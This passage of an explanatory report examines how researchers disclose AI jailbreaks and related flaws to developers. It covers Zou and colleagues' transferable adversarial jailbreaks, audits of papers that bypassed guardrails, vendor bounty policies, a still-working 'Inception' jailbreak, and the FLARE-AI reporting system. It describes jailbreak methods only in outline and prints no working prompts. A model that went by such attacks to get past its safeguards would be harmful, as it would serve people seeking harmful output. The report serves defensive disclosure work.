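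We also don't know how long secrecy can last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

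### Should the government decide?

According to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a requirement that it see significant findings first. The agency breaks foreign codes and helps protect government systems. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

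OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" because its interest in encryption is so strong. The government can also weigh intelligence that no company has. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, since codebreakers can use a weakness that nobody fixes. In this case the agency urged the owners of classified systems to replace their cryptography faster, which suggests that it put defence first, at least for those systems.

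Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would continue the research, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Pausing research is more drastic than withholding a result, because it stops defenders from finding further weaknesses. Requiring clearances could exclude many of the people best able to check the work, and some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own findings.

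Soghoian would instead brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST, the civilian standards agency, representing the government. CIRG urges AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. These proposals would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for secrecy, although listing the systems that resisted would also give attackers clues about those that did not. Software security sets deadlines for disclosure, but neither proposal does. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they will publish their methods. Their own migration date, in the first half of 2027, would be a sensible time for an independent panel to review whether the secrecy is still necessary.

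## How do researchers warn AI companies before posting a jailbreak, and does it work?

On July 27, 2023, Zou, Wang and two colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* on arXiv. The paper describes an automated way to produce jailbreaks, many of which also worked on models they were not designed for, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers said in the paper that they had told the companies behind these chatbots before publishing it.

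The researchers gave the companies at most a few days' notice. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week", and the paper came out on a Thursday. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* adds Meta to the list. One of the researchers worked at the Center, so it was in a position to know.

The researchers released the paper, their code and a website with examples. They chose examples in which the chatbots' answers were vague enough to do little harm. The paper included some of the text strings that worked as jailbreaks. According to Metz, the researchers withheld others to limit misuse. This probably did little to prevent it, since anyone could use the code to produce more.

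Zou and colleagues gave three reasons for disclosing the research in full: the techniques were simple to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team that wanted to misuse a model would have found them eventually. They added that people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks, so the extra harm would be small "for the time being". But they expected the risks to grow as companies let models act on their own.

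These reasons justify publishing the paper better than they justify releasing the code, which also helps people far less capable than a dedicated team. The argument that publication would add little harm was explicitly temporary, so researchers with a similar result today would have to make the case again.

### Does notice help if there is no fix?

Even the 90 days customary in software security would not have let the AI companies fix this problem completely. A company can block strings it has seen, but not every string the same method might produce. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that there was no obvious solution. Researchers had already spent nearly a decade trying and failing to stop similar attacks on image recognition.

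Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, explain that the disclosure routine from software security fits models badly because a weakness may be inherent to the model, or the company may have to retrain the model at great expense to remove it.

Sometimes fixing a jailbreak would also make the model less useful. In June 2026 the White House had a report on a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which is good at finding software flaws. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, and that Anthropic could not block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

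Delaying publication may only keep the public uninformed if there is no fix to wait for. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, decides case by case whether to warn the developer first about most flaws in a model's behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether publicity would help people choose safer products.

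Transluce treats universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, more like software flaws. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort. But Transluce defines a security vulnerability as something with a feasible technical fix, which a universal jailbreak may not have.

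Giving notice is still worthwhile, mainly because even partial defences help. The Center for AI Safety reported that the companies had taken "preliminary measures" against Zou and colleagues' attacks by the time its newsletter came out. A company can block the known attack strings, screen requests for dangerous content and look for accounts that are already using the jailbreak. These measures don't stop a determined expert, but they can stop people who copy a working example from a paper.

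Warning the developer is much less useful when people have already downloaded the model, as with Meta's Llama 2. For these models, Transluce allows itself to withhold dangerous details from the public altogether.

The full routine can work when a company can make an effective change. Lent and colleagues cite Carlini and others, who found a way to extract part of a commercial language model in 2024, reported it to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. That attack was not a jailbreak, and jailbreaks remain an open problem. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, within six hours of starting to test it. The institute's testers are specialists, so we can't infer from this how long an ordinary user would need.

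A few weeks' notice therefore seems reasonable for a jailbreak of a hosted model. It is only a small inconvenience to the author and gives the company time to do what it can. A delay of several months is harder to justify unless the company can say what it is working on.

### How often do papers report giving notice?

Lent and colleagues looked for evidence of coordinated disclosure in 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. They found the papers by searching the main archive of the field's conferences for terms associated with common attacks. They then read the sections of each paper likely to mention disclosure and searched the text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". No paper reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all.

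The result is less bad than it sounds, because some of the papers proposed defences and many of the attacks were on small models that the authors had trained themselves, which have no vendor to warn. Others targeted BERT and RoBERTa, older models from Google and Meta that people still use. But papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either. Some authors may have warned a company without saying so, which is one reason Lent and colleagues want authors to report disclosure in their papers. Lent and colleagues recommend notifying companies 60 to 90 days before publication.

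Lent and colleagues also excluded preprints, which left out the paper by Zou and colleagues, who did give AI companies notice. Lent's team feared that practice might be substantially worse outside reputable peer-reviewed venues.

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, checked this for a different kind of research. They studied 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents for hacking into computer systems. 35 came from a database of peer-reviewed work, and 19 were arXiv papers missing from that set. One author scored each paper on 11 aspects of ethics, two AI models scored them again as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

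The study found that 31 papers (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the work, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on how to stop AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the share reporting a measure rises to 33%. By contrast, 91% described precautions to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment.

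Nine papers reported getting around a model's guardrails, the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, but none mentioned telling the model's provider. Three papers did report warning providers about dangerous capabilities, so at least some researchers knew whom to contact. Happe and Cito think authors see a bypass as a by-product of building the agent, not a finding worth reporting. The practice goes back to the two early papers from which they traced the field, one of them their own.

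The audit does not separate new bypasses from old ones, so it is hard to say how much those nine reports would have helped. The provider probably already knew about any familiar bypass, so reporting a new one would be more valuable.

The preprints were no worse than the peer-reviewed papers on most measures. They were about 1.5 times as likely to discuss ethics, misuse, and the balance of harms and benefits. In each group, 21% to 23% of papers either bypassed guardrails or used a model with weak ones. Preprints more often released code or prompts that an attacker could use (68% against 40%). With so few papers, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the audit provides no evidence that peer review made authors more careful.

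### What conferences now require

Most of the papers predate the ethics rules that leading security conferences had in place for 2026. Happe and Cito compared the rules of six conferences, and the table shows the parts most relevant to disclosure. "Conditional" means the conference encourages the practice or requires it only in some cases, and a dash means Happe and Cito recorded no such rule.

| Conference | Ethics section | Analysis of harms and benefits | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse | Coordinated disclosure |
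|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – | – |
| ACM AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – | – |

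All six conferences can reject a paper that does not deal with ethics adequately. USENIX Security asks for the most, including a list of any risks the authors have not mitigated. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics, which gives authors little idea of what to write.

Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will have much effect, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without reducing any. The disclosure rules apply when researchers find a vulnerability, and authors who see a jailbreak as a means to an end may not consider it a vulnerability. Happe and Cito therefore recommend that authors also report guardrail bypasses to the model's provider.

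### What companies do with reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists compiled by the research firm Gartner. They found that 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI risks.

These averages include many companies that sell data tools or applications built on someone else's model. Model providers did better. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities or included AI products. Someone with a jailbreak for a leading chatbot can therefore usually find an address to write to, although it may not be the right one for reporting a jailbreak.

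Piao and colleagues also report that jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, but this figure covers only the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks. Three accepted them and eight excluded them. Those three policies represent about 1% of the vendors in the study, and most of the other vendors did not address jailbreaks.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks or other AI flaws. Google said that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible" and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. But a jailbreak can also harm people who have never used the product. OpenAI excluded some problems because nobody could fix them directly, and Meta excluded some that it could not reproduce consistently. By contrast, nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or part of it, accepted reports about it. Companies have an obvious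 commercial interest in preventing such copying.

The three companies that Metz named still exclude jailbreaks from their main public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but each has some other way to deal with them:

- **Anthropic** keeps jailbreaks out of its public bounty but asks researchers to email them to a dedicated address, according to Anthropic's policy of May 2026. It has also run a separate programme, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released.
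- **OpenAI** launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from it but periodically runs private programmes on particular harms, such as biological risks. It may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm if there is a clear way to fix them.
- **Google** left jailbreaks out of the AI bounty it announced in October 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, because it does not think a reward programme is the right way to handle problems with content. It still encourages researchers to report them.

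It makes sense for companies to limit bounties to specific, serious harms, because they would otherwise have to pay for many reports of minor problems, such as rude replies. But a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak when no private programme is open may get neither money nor a clear timetable.

Anthropic's disclosure terms illustrate the second problem. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. But it also asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. It is unclear whether these terms apply to jailbreaks sent by email, since the bounty excludes them. Authors who want a firm deadline can set one in their first message.

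A company may also acknowledge a report without fixing the jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news summary from December 5, relays a complaint by a security researcher who had reported two jailbreaks of Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic marked both "resolved" and did not answer further messages, and that the same prompts for one of them, called Inception, still worked months later. This is one person's account, reported secondhand, and the summary does not establish what Anthropic had changed. But such claims are easy to test, and companies could avoid these disputes by asking the researcher to try the jailbreak again before they close a report. Transluce withholds some of its attack strings so that it can check whether a developer has fixed the wider problem or only blocked the examples it was sent.

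### Sending one report to every developer

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, warning only one company leaves the others exposed. Zou and colleagues had at least four companies to contact. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes another jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. Its author warned the companies where it was possible to find out how to report it, then published a general description without the prompt, despite having worried that even this might let someone reconstruct it.

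*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for people who report them, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have since built a version of that system, described in *FLARE-AI* (2026). Before building it, they compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

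Many researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The reporting forms varied widely, from seven fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 in one run by MITRE, a US research nonprofit. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The team also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

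With FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in one form with six required fields, which asks for more details only where they are relevant. The system suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases to send the report to, and the researcher chooses among them. FLARE-AI then sends each recipient a version that software can read and sort. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default.

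The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University already offers a human-run version of this service, helping researchers and vendors handle software flaws that affect many products. In April 2025 it published a joint notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about flaws in several companies' models. One of the two jailbreaks has the same name, Inception, as the one in the Greek report. If they are the same jailbreak, at least one version of it still worked more than 19 months after the public notice.

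Legal protection is usually a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules. Testing a jailbreak may break the company's terms of use, so reporting one can mean admitting a breach. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Anthropic offers one but reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Transluce may give no advance notice to companies that lack a safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against researchers, which gives companies an incentive to be fair.

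Sending reports more widely also makes a working jailbreak more likely to leak, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports, but it cannot control what recipients do with them. Companies will also finish their defences at different times, and the author still has to choose one publication date. A reasonable compromise would be to tell every affected developer what kind of flaw it is and send the working prompt only to those with a secure way to receive it.

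Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form by having security researchers report real flaws they had already found, and fixed the parts that caused trouble. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.
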